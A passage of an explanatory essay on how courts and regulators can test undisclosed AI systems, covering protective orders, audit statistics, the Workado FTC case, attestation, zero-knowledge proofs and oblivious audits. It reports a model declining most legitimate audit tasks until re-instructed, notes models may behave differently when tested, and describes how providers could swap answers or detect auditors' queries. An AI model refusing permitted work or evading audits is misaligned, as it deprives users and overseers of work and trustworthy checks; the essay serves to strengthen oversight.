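Cen and colleagues also measure the benefit of access by what the requesting party would have to spend to get equivalent access another way, because a judge can't know in advance whether the evidence will prove the claim. By that measure, the weights of a model that cost $100 million to train would score very high, even if the case depended on one payroll record. A rough estimate of how much each item would help settle the disputed point is more useful.

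Judges should also score each item separately. Suppose the insurer adds the company's design notes, with a benefit of 1 and a risk of 1, to its request for logs. The notes alone fail with a ratio of 1, but the combined request has a ratio of 8 ÷ 4 = 2, just enough to pass.

### Safeguards and how they fail

The usual protective order lets only lawyers and outside experts see the secret material. California's statute on trade secrets in criminal cases lets the judge examine each expert's employment history and reject anyone who competes with the owner, unless no other expert is available. That exception matters in a small field, where the people best able to read a program may be those who build similar ones. Under such an order, a client may also have to decide whether to settle based on evidence that his own expert can't describe to him.

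Holders can also set conditions that no expert would accept. In *Pickett*, the state insisted on $1 million in automatic liability for any mishandling of the code, even by accident, and $3 million in insurance, terms that Adams doubted any expert would agree to. The New Jersey Appellate Division found no precedent for them. It noted that the model order for patent cases in Northern California, which covers some of the most valuable software in the world, contains no financial penalty. Anyone who violates a protective order already risks punishment for contempt of court.

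Some orders confine the review to a secure room with a computer that is not connected to the internet. This protects the code well, but an expert who can't run the program, use analysis software or consult a colleague may learn very little there. The order should list what the expert may do as well as what is forbidden. For version 3.2, it might say:

> The company will provide a computer running version 3.2 with the insurer's settings. The expert may install analysis software, submit test claims, save the results and print up to 50 pages of code. The company may check that nobody removes other material, but it may not read the expert's notes or record the expert's tests.

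A judge may also appoint a neutral expert under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. Both sides can question the expert, and in most civil cases the judge decides how they share the fee. The software company has less to fear from one neutral expert than from a consultant working for its opponent. But jurors may defer to a witness chosen by the court, so one mistake by the expert could decide the case. Both sides should see the expert's questions, methods and results, even if only the expert sees the code.

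JAMS, a large American arbitration company, has made this the standard arrangement in its rules for AI disputes, which took effect in June 2024. When an AI system is in dispute, only experts agreed on by the parties or designated by the arbitrator may inspect the models, software and training data. They work in a secure environment that the disclosing party sets up, and they may not take the materials away. This avoids months of argument about access, but it also leaves the challenger without an expert of its own who has seen the system. A customer should consider this before signing a contract that adopts these rules.

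Training data needs a different arrangement from source code. The law firm Sterne Kessler notes that there is usually far too much of it, in too many formats, for people to read, so the parties have to agree on ways to search it. In the copyright lawsuit brought by The New York Times and other newspapers, OpenAI set up two virtual machines, which the court called "the sandbox," so that the newspapers' lawyers and experts could search the training data for the newspapers' articles.

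In November 2024, after the newspapers had spent more than 150 hours on this work, all their programs and search results disappeared from one of the machines. The newspapers said OpenAI's engineers had erased them, and OpenAI blamed how the newspapers had used the machine. OpenAI recovered much of the data but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could no longer use it to show where their articles had gone into the models. An order for a sandbox should therefore require a neutral company to keep daily backups, so that it matters much less who caused a loss.

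The two sides later agreed that OpenAI would search for the newspapers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. Such a search can miss paraphrases, short excerpts and copies on other websites. It also requires trusting the company that holds the data to do the search. In a copyright case against Meta, a link in a document Meta had produced led the authors to two internal databases that Meta had never searched. The court allowed the authors further discovery.

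Handing over logs can compromise the privacy of people who aren't in the lawsuit. OpenAI objected to keeping and producing users' conversations for this reason. In late 2025 the magistrate judge ordered it to hand over a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and the protective order in the case limits who can read them. But people sometimes reveal who they are in what they write, and software that removes names and addresses can miss this.

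Protective orders can also keep a serious flaw secret from others it affects. FST had been used in thousands of prosecutions, but the defense team that found its hidden function had seen the code under a protective order. According to the digital rights group EFF, the code became public only after journalists at ProPublica persuaded the court to release it. When a system affects many people, the order should let either side ask the judge for permission to warn them about serious flaws.

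### The European Union

EU law makes source code a last resort for regulators. Article 74 of the AI Act gives national authorities access to a developer's documentation and to the data it used to train and test a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. Under paragraph 13, they may see the source code only if they make a reasoned request, need the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have either exhausted the tests and checks they can do with the data and documents or found them insufficient. The Texas judge similarly thought that X should have tried less sensitive sources first.

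The requirements that regulators would be checking don't apply yet. An amendment to the Act postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026. Article 74 doesn't give private litigants any access.

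Individuals can rely on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit check found she couldn't afford it. The credit agency said explaining its assessment would reveal trade secrets.

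The EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand of how the agency had used her data to reach its result. A mathematical formula would not be enough. It might help, for example, to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the agency believes the explanation contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much she may see. A member state may not rule out access in every case that involves a trade secret.

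Chubbs had to show why he needed the code before anyone outside the company could look at it. Under the EU ruling, the authority or court examines the secret material first and then decides how much of it the individual needs, so she doesn't have to justify a request for something she has never seen. But the authority needs staff who can understand the material, and she has to trust a decision based on evidence she may not see.

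The ruling covers only decisions about people that are based on their personal data. If version 3.2 refused an Austrian driver's windshield claim, she could probably use the ruling to find out which facts had counted against her, but her insurer couldn't use it to find out how often the program was wrong.

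## Testing the system from outside

The judge has now given the insurer's expert query access to version 3.2. That is enough to check the company's statement that the program refused at most 2 percent of the claims that a panel of senior adjusters would have paid, and paid at most 10 percent of those the panel would have refused. The result will mean little if either side can steer the test, so the parties should agree on these steps before it starts.

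1. The company puts version 3.2 on a server with the insurer's settings and leaves it alone until the test ends. The expert sends the same 20 files on the first and last days. A few answers may differ, because AI systems don't always repeat themselves, but if many do, the company has to explain why.
2. A computer picks the test files at random from the windshield claims that customers filed between January and March 2026, after the company had finished version 3.2. Neither side chooses them, and the program can't have learned from them in training.
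3. Each panel member decides every file without knowing what the program or the other members decided. The insurer's own adjusters do the same, since the company also claimed to beat them.
4. The parties write down the number of files, the number of errors allowed, and what happens when the program crashes, gives no answer or meets a file that divides the panel. The judge receives this document before anyone runs a file.
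5. The expert's computer logs every run with its time, input and output, including practice runs and runs that somebody stopped halfway.

The insurer already knows the outcomes of these claims. If the program now refuses a claim that the insurer paid, an employee may have changed the original decision. A few mismatches could be ordinary variation between runs, but many would undermine the company's statement that nobody changed a decision.

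### Black-box studies

Forensic science has a well-developed version of this test. In 2016 PCAST, the council of scientists and engineers that advised President Obama, reviewed methods that compare traces from a crime scene, such as fingerprints, bullets and bite marks, with a suspect's. Many of these methods depend on an examiner's judgment, which nobody can inspect directly. PCAST called for black-box studies, in which researchers who know which samples match give many pairs to many examiners and count the wrong answers. In an addendum, PCAST repeated that this is the only way to establish that such a method is reliable.

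PCAST treated methods with fixed, written steps differently from an examiner's judgment, because researchers can check each step separately. For this purpose, a neural network is more like the examiner, because nobody wrote down its rules.

Besides the five steps above, the council requires that a study use samples of the same quality as those in real cases, that people with no stake in the outcome run or oversee it, that other scientists can see the data, and that separate groups reach similar results. Almost any test that a company runs on its own product fails the second of these requirements. Sharing the data is awkward for an undisclosed system, since a company can train on test questions once it has seen them. PCAST recommended publishing the problems from examiners' proficiency tests after each test, and a court could do the same with its test files after removing customers' names.

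Two properly designed studies of fingerprint examiners existed by then. PCAST calculated from their results that examiners could be declaring false matches as often as once in 306 cases by one study and once in 18 by the other. Mock jurors in an online experiment guessed that such mistakes were far rarer, about one in 5.5 million comparisons. A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit had testified to one error in 11 million cases, because the FBI knew of only one mistake in that many identifications. He was assuming that every mistake had come to light. Counting customer complaints about the windshield program would understate its errors in the same way.

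The fingerprint examiners also knew they were being tested, so PCAST warned that their error rate in real cases could be higher. It preferred to slip test samples into ordinary work, much as US airport security sends hidden weapons through its own checkpoints. The unrehearsed demonstration described earlier likewise hides test claims among ordinary ones.

An examiner or a program can also decline to answer. PCAST describes a hypothetical method that gives 990 inconclusive results, 10 false matches and no correct answers in 1,000 tests. Its false match rate is 1 percent of all tests but 100 percent of conclusive tests. PCAST would tell the jury the second figure, since inconclusive results rarely serve as evidence against anyone. If an AI product passes its hardest cases to staff, the expert should report both figures.

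A good study supports a method only under the conditions it covered. PCAST accepted DNA software such as TrueAllele for three-person mixtures, provided that the smallest contributor supplied at least a fifth of the intact DNA and the sample was large enough. It found too little published evidence at the time to go beyond that range. PCAST left it to the courts to decide whether to admit evidence from methods that no such study supports.

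### How many files are enough

Suppose the company advertises 98 percent accuracy, and the program gets 170 of 200 test files right. That is 85 percent, but the company may say that it was unlucky with the files. A confidence interval shows how much luck could explain. The Wilson method calculates it from the share of correct answers (*p*) and the number of files (*n*), with *z* = 1.96 for the usual 95 percent level:

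interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here the interval runs from about 79 to 89 percent. The advertised 98 percent is far outside it, so the claim fails. If the program were right 98 percent of the time, it would do this badly in fewer than one in a trillion such tests. PCAST considers four common formulas for the interval acceptable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on small AI tests and found that the Wilson and Jeffreys methods did best.

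A perfect score needs the same care. If a system fails with probability *f* each time, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − f)^n. The highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on designing job tests for people who may use AI, uses this bound to work out how many trial runs a test question needs.

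| Trials without a failure | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 25 | 11 percent |
| 100 | 3 percent |
| 300 | 1 percent |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent |

300 trials without a failure support the claim that a system fails less than about 1 percent of the time, but not that it never fails. A product that fails on half a percent of requests would pass 300 trials in a row about 22 percent of the time, yet it would produce 5,000 failures in a million requests.

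For the windshield program, a test on 149 files that the panel would have paid would be just enough to show a wrongful refusal rate below 2 percent, provided the program refused none of them. The company should want a longer test, because a program that wrongly refuses only 1 percent of valid claims, well within the limit, would fail this one 78 percent of the time. With 1,000 files, the parties can allow 12 mistakes, and the same program would pass about 79 percent of the time. But senior adjusters would have to read all those files, which could cost more than the dispute is worth.

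A small test is often inconclusive. If it finds three wrongful refusals in 150 files, the observed rate is 2 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 5.7 percent. With a result like that, the outcome of the case may depend on who bears the burden of proof.

All these formulas assume that the files are independent. An expert learns less from 50 claims from the same hailstorm, with similar photographs of similar damage, than from 50 claims from different days. Running one file ten times shows how much the program's answers vary, but it isn't equivalent to testing ten independent files.

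### The best of 20 tries

A program that is right 85 percent of the time will score 91 or more on about 6 percent of tests made up of 100 random questions. If its maker runs 20 such tests, each with new questions, the chance that at least one score reaches 91 is about two in three. The maker can then truthfully advertise that score and leave out the other 19, even though the program is still right only 85 percent of the time.

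The log of every run shows this trick and lets the expert correct for it. The correction in the paper on job tests works here too. It divides the accepted risk of a fluke, normally 5 percent, by the number of strategies tried. With 20 tries, the limit for each is 0.25 percent, and the best score would have to reach 95 to be good evidence that the program is right more than 85 percent of the time.

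Companies can inflate their test scores without intending to. Engineers routinely adjust a system prompt, run the test again and keep whichever version scored best. The remedy is to choose the version first, then test it once on questions that nobody used while choosing.

### When most alarms are false

An accuracy figure can mislead even when the company measured it honestly. Suppose a program that detects AI-written essays correctly classifies 98 percent of AI-written essays and 98 percent of human-written ones. A university runs it on 10,000 essays, of which 100 are AI-written. It catches 98 of those, but it also flags 198 of the 9,900 human-written essays. Only 98 of the 296 flagged essays are AI-written, so about two-thirds of the flagged students did nothing wrong.

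PCAST gives the general formula:

share of alarms that are right = B ÷ (B + odds against)

*B* is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate, here 0.98 ÷ 0.02 = 49. The odds against are the number of innocent cases for each guilty one, here 99. The share of alarms that are right is therefore 49 ÷ (49 + 99), or 33 percent. If half the essays were AI-written, the odds against would be 1 and 98 percent of the alarms would be right. So a seller who tests on an even mix, as developers often do, gets a figure that is of little use to a university where cheating is rare. The expert should ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, and find out how common the behavior being detected is among the people the program will judge.

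### Workado

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text for $49 a month and advertised it as 98.3 percent accurate. In its complaint, the FTC alleges that the company had neither built the tool's model nor tested it on the kind of writing its customers submitted, mostly marketing copy.

Two students in Norway, Sivesind and Winje, had built the model for a bachelor's thesis on detecting machine-written academic text, and anyone could download it. Their thesis, *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, reports accuracy of about 98 percent on research abstracts, the kind of text they had trained it on. Their tests on other kinds of writing were also public. According to the FTC, the model's best accuracy on a mix of human- and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5 percent, and it recognized AI-written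 non-academic text only 53.2 percent of the time.

Many accounts of the case, including the FTC's first announcement, give 53 percent as the detector's accuracy. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) more carefully ties the figure to AI-generated text. The 53.2 percent is therefore a detection rate and doesn't measure how the model handled human writing. If that figure and the 74.5 percent came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model must have been right on about 96 percent of the human ones. It would then have missed nearly half of the AI-written texts but rarely flagged human writing. That is much better than a coin toss, the FTC's comparison, but still well short of 98 percent accuracy on both kinds of text.

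Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order 3–0 in August 2025. The *Decision and Order* bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It also lists records that would help anyone examine a company's test. Workado must keep the test protocol and the reasons for it, the test data and its sources, the steps it took to keep training data out of the test, its reasons for thinking the data suits the product's expected uses, and the tables of right and wrong answers. It must also keep any test that contradicts its claims, so it can't publish the best of 20 results and delete the rest. FTC staff may pose as customers to check on the company.

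Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to require independent testing as well. The agency refused, saying the order already dealt with the conduct in the complaint. The refusal is defensible for a cheap writing tool, but it means Workado can keep testing its own product, which PCAST would not accept for evidence in a criminal trial.

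### When more queries can replace access

A judge who has allowed queries but refused access to the weights needs to know which questions queries can settle. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, studied this with AI systems whose true behavior they knew. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the system a probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how large it was, and ran each combination 64 times.

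| The auditor's task | Systems audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a system treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Spot answers that the developer swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | Seeing inside the system |
| Tell whether a language model's reply is a lie | Four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights | Seeing the hidden layer nearest the output |

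In the two-group task, the probe estimated the difference between the system's average predictions for the two groups, on a scale from 0 to 1. With all but the smallest probes, going from 4 queries to 100 cut the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10. Access to the system's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference is a property of the system's answers, so enough answers reveal it. A job applicant who suspects that screening software marks down older people would probably gain more from permission to send it many test applications than from a copy of its weights.

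Swapped answers are different because each is a genuine decision by the genuine program, but about another claim. Suppose the insurer's expert sends a claim with a badly cracked windshield, which the program would refuse. The company secretly gives the program a similar claim that it would pay, and reports "pay" to the expert. Nothing in the word "pay" shows which claim produced it.

Goyal and colleagues scored the probes by the chance that they would rate a random swapped answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes given only the yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or the number of queries, up to 1,400 per system. To do better, a probe would have had to predict the system's answer to the real input, which amounts to rebuilding the system. On average, the score rose by 0.08 when the probe also had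 the number behind each decision, by a further 0.06 with the layer nearest the output, and by another 0.05 with the layer nearest the input, which probably keeps traces of the claim itself. Together, these gains raised the average score to only about 0.69, so even deep access left many swaps undetected.

A dishonest company could fake the internal layers too, although that takes more work. Cryptographic proofs, which the next section covers, can tie an answer to a particular program and input. The insurer can also compare the answers with how version 3.2 decided these claims before anyone planned a test, which wasn't possible with the probes. If the company now swaps answers, some will contradict those earlier decisions.

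The results on lies fall between the other two. A probe trained on 3,000 transcripts with no access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 of a probe with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer. Extra data made up for most of the missing access, and a probe with 3,000 transcripts and access to one layer scored 0.98. But on kinds of lies that the probes had not seen in training, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. An expert who presents results from a lie detector for AI in court should have to show that it works on the kind of lie in dispute.

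Most of this evidence comes from tiny systems, and the classifiers took only five numbers as input. The paper's contour charts also show the best of 64 runs for each combination, which makes the probes look more effective than they typically were, although other charts give averages. The broad pattern is still a sensible guide for a judge. More queries are often enough to measure a system's behavior, but a party who suspects that the holder is tampering with the answers needs another source of evidence.

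### Failing to show an ability

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, had language models audit small networks that were trained on simulated patients to predict deaths after a type of brain hemorrhage. They planted a bias in one network by training it on records that left out many deaths among women farmers over 65. They then asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to find groups of patients whose predicted risk looked wrong and, in other runs, to repair the network.

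The model had no tools at first, and its only standing instruction was to answer the user's request. It declined 17 of 21 audit and repair tasks on the grounds that the questions had no unique answer. Liu and Yang then added a paragraph telling it to make the most defensible choice when a question left something open, and to carry on. The tasks stayed the same, and it declined none of 24. When they also let it run calculations, it found the biased group in all six runs. A tester who stopped after the first instruction might have reported that the model couldn't do the work.

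When a tester fails to get a system to do something, the reason may be the test rather than the system. Better instructions, a calculator or further training may bring out an ability the system already had. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. The failure-rate formula assumes that questions are drawn at random, but an outsider who wants a harmful answer keeps changing the question until one works. Even without changing the question, someone who tries 1,000 times against a safeguard that fails in half a percent of attempts has a 99 percent chance of getting through at least once.

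A judge faced with a claim that a system cannot do something can ask for the testers themselves to be tested. Liu and Yang could tell whether a test had succeeded because they had planted the bias themselves, and they checked for false alarms on networks with nothing planted. Similarly, a developer could hide known faults in copies of its system and see how many the testers find.

Suppose that, based on the other evidence, there is a 50 percent chance that the real system has such a fault. If the testers find 90 percent of the planted faults and none in the real system, that chance falls to about 9 percent. If they find only 10 percent of the planted faults and also none in the real system, it falls to about 47 percent. These figures assume that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. They may well be harder to find, so the developer shouldn't decide where to hide the planted ones.

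## Proving a claim without revealing the system

The insurer's expert can submit files for version 3.2 to process, but has to trust the company that version 3.2 produced the answers. The company could load a different program onto the server or replace some of the answers. Cryptography and special hardware can rule out much of this without showing the expert any code or weights. They prove narrow facts, such as which file ran, but can't by themselves prove that a program works well.

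### Publishing a hash

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string that works like a fingerprint. Changing one weight in a model changes the string completely. For a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string, or to make a second file that produces the same string.

On the day the insurer sues, the software company can hash version 3.2 and submit the resulting string to the court without revealing anything about the program. If the judge later orders the company to give the program to a neutral expert, the expert hashes it again. A matching string proves that the company had this same program when it submitted the original string. The insurer can do the same with its test files, so that the company can check afterward that nobody swapped in harder ones.

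The hash match doesn't prove that customers were using that file. It also doesn't show how the program behaves, because a hash only identifies a program (Imamura, 2026, *Attestable Audit*).

An outsider can uncover hashed content if it is easy to guess. If Nate had published the hash of its automation rate in whole percentages, anyone could have hashed all 101 possible answers to see which one matched. Adding a long random string to the document before hashing it prevents this. A claimant could also file hashes of ten contradictory forecasts and later reveal only the correct one, so a judge should accept only one filing per question.

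### Secure hardware

Some chips can run a program in an enclave, a sealed part of the computer whose memory even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. The chip can then issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program ran on which data. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test a secret model with secret questions:

1. The enclave starts up and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement of what software has loaded, and both sides compare it with the published version.
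2. The developer encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them. The auditor does the same with the audit code and test data.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result.
4. The chip signs a record that ties the result to the hashes of the weights, code and data, and the enclave posts the record in a public log.
5. When a customer uses the model later, an enclave checks that its weights have the same hash and attaches a signed record to each answer.

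The team tried this on Amazon's enclaves with a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without an enclave and $0.12 on a graphics chip (GPU). At the measured speeds, that many tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and eight minutes on the GPU. Fifteen hours is tolerable for a single court-ordered test but not for a product with many customers. The team expects that enclaves on newer GPUs could cut the overhead to about five times.

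A bigger problem is that the model had to be compressed to fit. The compressed version scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test, while a fuller version on the GPU, which could also take in more text at once, scored 58.9 percent. The design can prove that a small model was made from a large one, and Schnabl and colleagues would let a developer audit the small model and deploy the large one. A judge shouldn't accept an audit of the small model as evidence about the large one when the claim sets a limit as tight as 2 percent wrongful refusals.

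Imamura's design, published in October 2026, extends the idea to secret source code. One enclave builds a program from the source code and signs a record linking the two. Another runs the agreed checks on the same code and signs the findings. An outsider can then compare the hashes to confirm that the running program came from the code that passed the checks. So far Imamura has built only the auditing enclave, which ran a security scanner on a Python script.

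A developer can run many audits in an enclave and show only the favorable ones. To prevent this, Imamura proposes that whoever relies on the audit specify it in advance.

Everyone also has to trust the chip maker. Imamura cites an attack called TEE.fail, in which researchers extracted the secret signing keys from current chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. Someone with such a key can forge records. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so a neutral company should host the machine instead of the software company. If the chip maker later withdraws its approval of a flawed chip setup, records signed under that setup stop passing the check. The parties should therefore keep the weights and test data until the trial is over, in case they have to rerun the test.

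Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use attestation in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit. This works only if the operator set up attestation before the accident. Version 3.2's decisions from early 2026 have no signed records, and nobody can create them now. Even with signed records, an employee could change a decision after it left the enclave, so customers would need to receive the signed record with each decision.

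### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), a security firm's blog post, gives a simple example. A user secretly enters 2 and 3 into a program that adds numbers, and gets a proof that the program ran correctly and returned 5. Anyone can verify the proof without learning whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

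For an AI model, the secret is the weights. The company first publishes their hash. When the model answers a question, the company's software expresses the whole computation as equations and produces a proof that the hashed weights, applied to that question, give that answer. The expert checks the proof without seeing the weights. The proof requirement would have stopped the swapped answers in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, since an answer to a different question would fail the check. Unlike attestation, this method doesn't depend on a chip maker.

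Cost is the main obstacle. The figures below come, in order, from *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), *Sable* (2026) and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026).

| Model | What the researchers proved | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, from 2019 | A run on 16 tokens | About 525 seconds, without a GPU |
| 7 billion weights | A run on 1,024 tokens | 34 seconds, 341 times as long as an ordinary run |
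| 32 billion weights | The exact computation, but without hiding the weights yet | Roughly 15 to 25 seconds per 1,000 tokens, at the reported rate |
| 70 billion weights | Five of 163 chunks of a run on at most eight tokens | 1,259 seconds |

These times are hard to compare. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion weights using zkLLM, the proof software listed at 34 seconds in the table. It also describes a method that takes milliseconds but gives a weaker guarantee, because it reveals and checks only some of the model's internal values.

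Even so, proofs are already practical for some court tests. If version 3.2 were a text model with 7 billion weights and each claim had about 1,000 tokens, proving its answers to 1,000 test files at 34 seconds each would take less than ten hours. Proofs may soon be practical for larger models too. According to *Sable*, a system called FlashProve has proved runs of a much larger model, with the weights hidden, using a similar amount of computation for each weight in use.

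Proving only part of a run saves time but can miss cheating. In the test on 70 billion weights, the company would first have to commit to the whole run, then prove three chunks picked at random and two fixed ones. Any of the five would reveal that the company had used a different model throughout, but the random picks would catch a single altered chunk only about 2 percent of the time.

Google showed another way such a proof can fail. In March 2026, its researchers announced that a future quantum computer could break the elliptic curve cryptography that protects cryptocurrencies with far fewer resources than previously estimated. They withheld the circuit (the sequence of operations the quantum computer would perform) because attackers could use it. Instead, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) offers a zero-knowledge proof that the researchers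 have a circuit of a stated size that does a key part of the calculation correctly on most inputs. A public program tested the secret circuit on about 9,000 random inputs and counted the operations it needed.

Two weeks later, Trail of Bits forged a better result after finding that the program would carry out a malformed instruction without counting it. The fake proof passed Google's check even though it claimed a circuit with none of the most resource-intensive operations, which is absurd. Google fixed the program, and Trail of Bits says the scientific claims are unaffected. The mathematics of the proof system had worked, but the program whose output it proved was faulty. A party who offers a zero-knowledge proof in court should therefore publish the checking program, which contains no secrets, and give the other side's experts time to attack it.

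### Hiding the questions from the provider

A company can also cheat by finding out what an auditor is looking for. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked which searches Japanese regulators ran in its public ad library, ran the same searches itself, and deleted the scam ads it found.

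In tests for bias, a few changed answers can be enough. If 400 test cases are split evenly between two groups, a provider can hide one percentage point of difference in how often each group gets a favorable decision by changing just two answers. Godinot and colleagues' protocol makes this harder:

1. The provider and auditor agree on a large set of cases.
2. The provider's system answers all of them, and the provider commits to the table of answers so that it can't change them later.
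3. The auditor looks up a random sample of the answers with a technique called private information retrieval, which keeps the provider from learning which rows the auditor read. On a table big enough for a million yes-or-no answers, a lookup takes about a millisecond.
4. The auditor measures the bias and also checks some canaries, cases whose true answers the auditor already knows.

The researchers calculated how often an audit would catch a provider trying to hide half of its bias. For a program predicting reoffending, with race as the protected attribute, an ordinary audit using 50 canaries would detect the cheating 68 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent under the new protocol. For hate speech detection in different languages, the chance of detection rose only from 1.5 to 2.8 percent, because there was little bias to hide and one group made up 8 percent of the cases.

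The increase to 90 percent assumes that the provider changes 156 answers, removing all of its apparent racial bias, to be confident of passing. If the provider changed about 78 answers instead, the researchers' formula gives a 68 percent chance that the canaries would catch it, as before. That provider would still fail the audit about half the time, since its sampled answers might look slightly worse than the full set. The protocol therefore helps, but less than the detection rates suggest.

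The method suits the windshield dispute. If the expert asked for answers to 10,000 old claims and privately looked up 1,000 of them, staff deciding all 10,000 by hand at six minutes each would need 1,000 hours, instead of 100 hours for 1,000 claims. But the company could still give its best answers to the whole set and treat real customers worse.

### Answers that anyone can check

Some outputs can be checked without any of these methods. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA challenge number, which means finding the two primes that multiply to give it. Much of the internet's encryption has relied on this being too hard for very large numbers. Finding the primes took a great deal of computing, but anyone can check them by multiplying them on a laptop, so neither side in a lawsuit would need an expert to confirm the result.

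Nobody can tell from the primes how much of the work Claude did. AI agents adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs, so the people who wrote that software also contributed, as did whoever chose the approach and corrected the agents. To back a claim that an AI system factored the number on its own, its developer would need a record of every instruction people gave it. The developer would also have to say how many other problems the system had tried and failed to solve.

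Formal proofs are another example. A mathematician or an AI writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. But a correct proof is useless if it proves the wrong theorem. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that such proofs depend heavily on how the theorem is worded, and that checking the wording often takes a human expert.

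Green was writing about two attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with Claude. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), one weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other works on a cut-down version of AES, a common cipher. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours on a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone can check it by using the code to recover a key and forge a signature. The AES result is a faster method of attack, which is much harder to check. Anthropic could publish both in detail because neither affected any system in use.

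### When the evidence is dangerous

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that readers cannot check. The companies say that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They also say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies don't disclose which algorithms are affected, what resources an attack would need, which models were involved or how much of the work people did. They are withholding their methods so that attackers can't use them.

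There is still good reason to believe the weaknesses exist. The companies are competitors, and both are moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than planned. The National Security Agency, which employs many cryptographers, had called for an immediate transition three days before. But the companies benefit when people think their models are powerful. A judge could reasonably conclude that the companies probably found real weaknesses, but couldn't say how serious they are or whether a model found them without much help.

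Anyone who needs a firmer answer has several options for confidential review. The US government already has the findings and the expertise to assess them. But the NSA also breaks codes, so it isn't a neutral judge of which weaknesses the public should know about. In *Un cri de cœur chiffré*, Grubbs (2026) mentions a report that the agency asked the labs to pause this research and limit further work to small teams cooperating with it. Grubbs, a cryptographer at the University of Michigan, fears that such restrictions could stifle independent research, which would also leave fewer outsiders able to check the labs or the agency.

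Independent cryptographers could review the findings instead. Anthropic tried this with a different set of results, about lattices, a family of mathematical problems that underlies some of the post-quantum standards. On November 16, it gave the results to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose 21 members serve in a personal capacity. Two weeks later, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack was theoretically important but would take far more computation against the current standards than the best attacks already known. Outsiders thus learned of a limitation that the company's interest in impressive results might have obscured. The group also asked AI labs to disclose which cryptographic systems had resisted attack and how hard the labs had tried to break them, information needed to judge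 a claim that a model can't break something.

Reviewers of the December findings would have to keep much more information secret, but they could say publicly whether the weaknesses are real, roughly what an attack would cost, and whether the records support the companies' account of what their models did. Neither the companies nor the NSA should choose all the reviewers.

A challenge would reveal even less. The examiner creates a new encryption key, gives the company the public half and asks it to find the secret half. Only someone with a working attack could do this, and the examiner wouldn't need to see the method. This may not be possible in December's case, because exploiting a weakness that poses no immediate threat might take too much computation. The company could then attack a shorter key, and reviewers would have to judge how the computation needed grows with key length.

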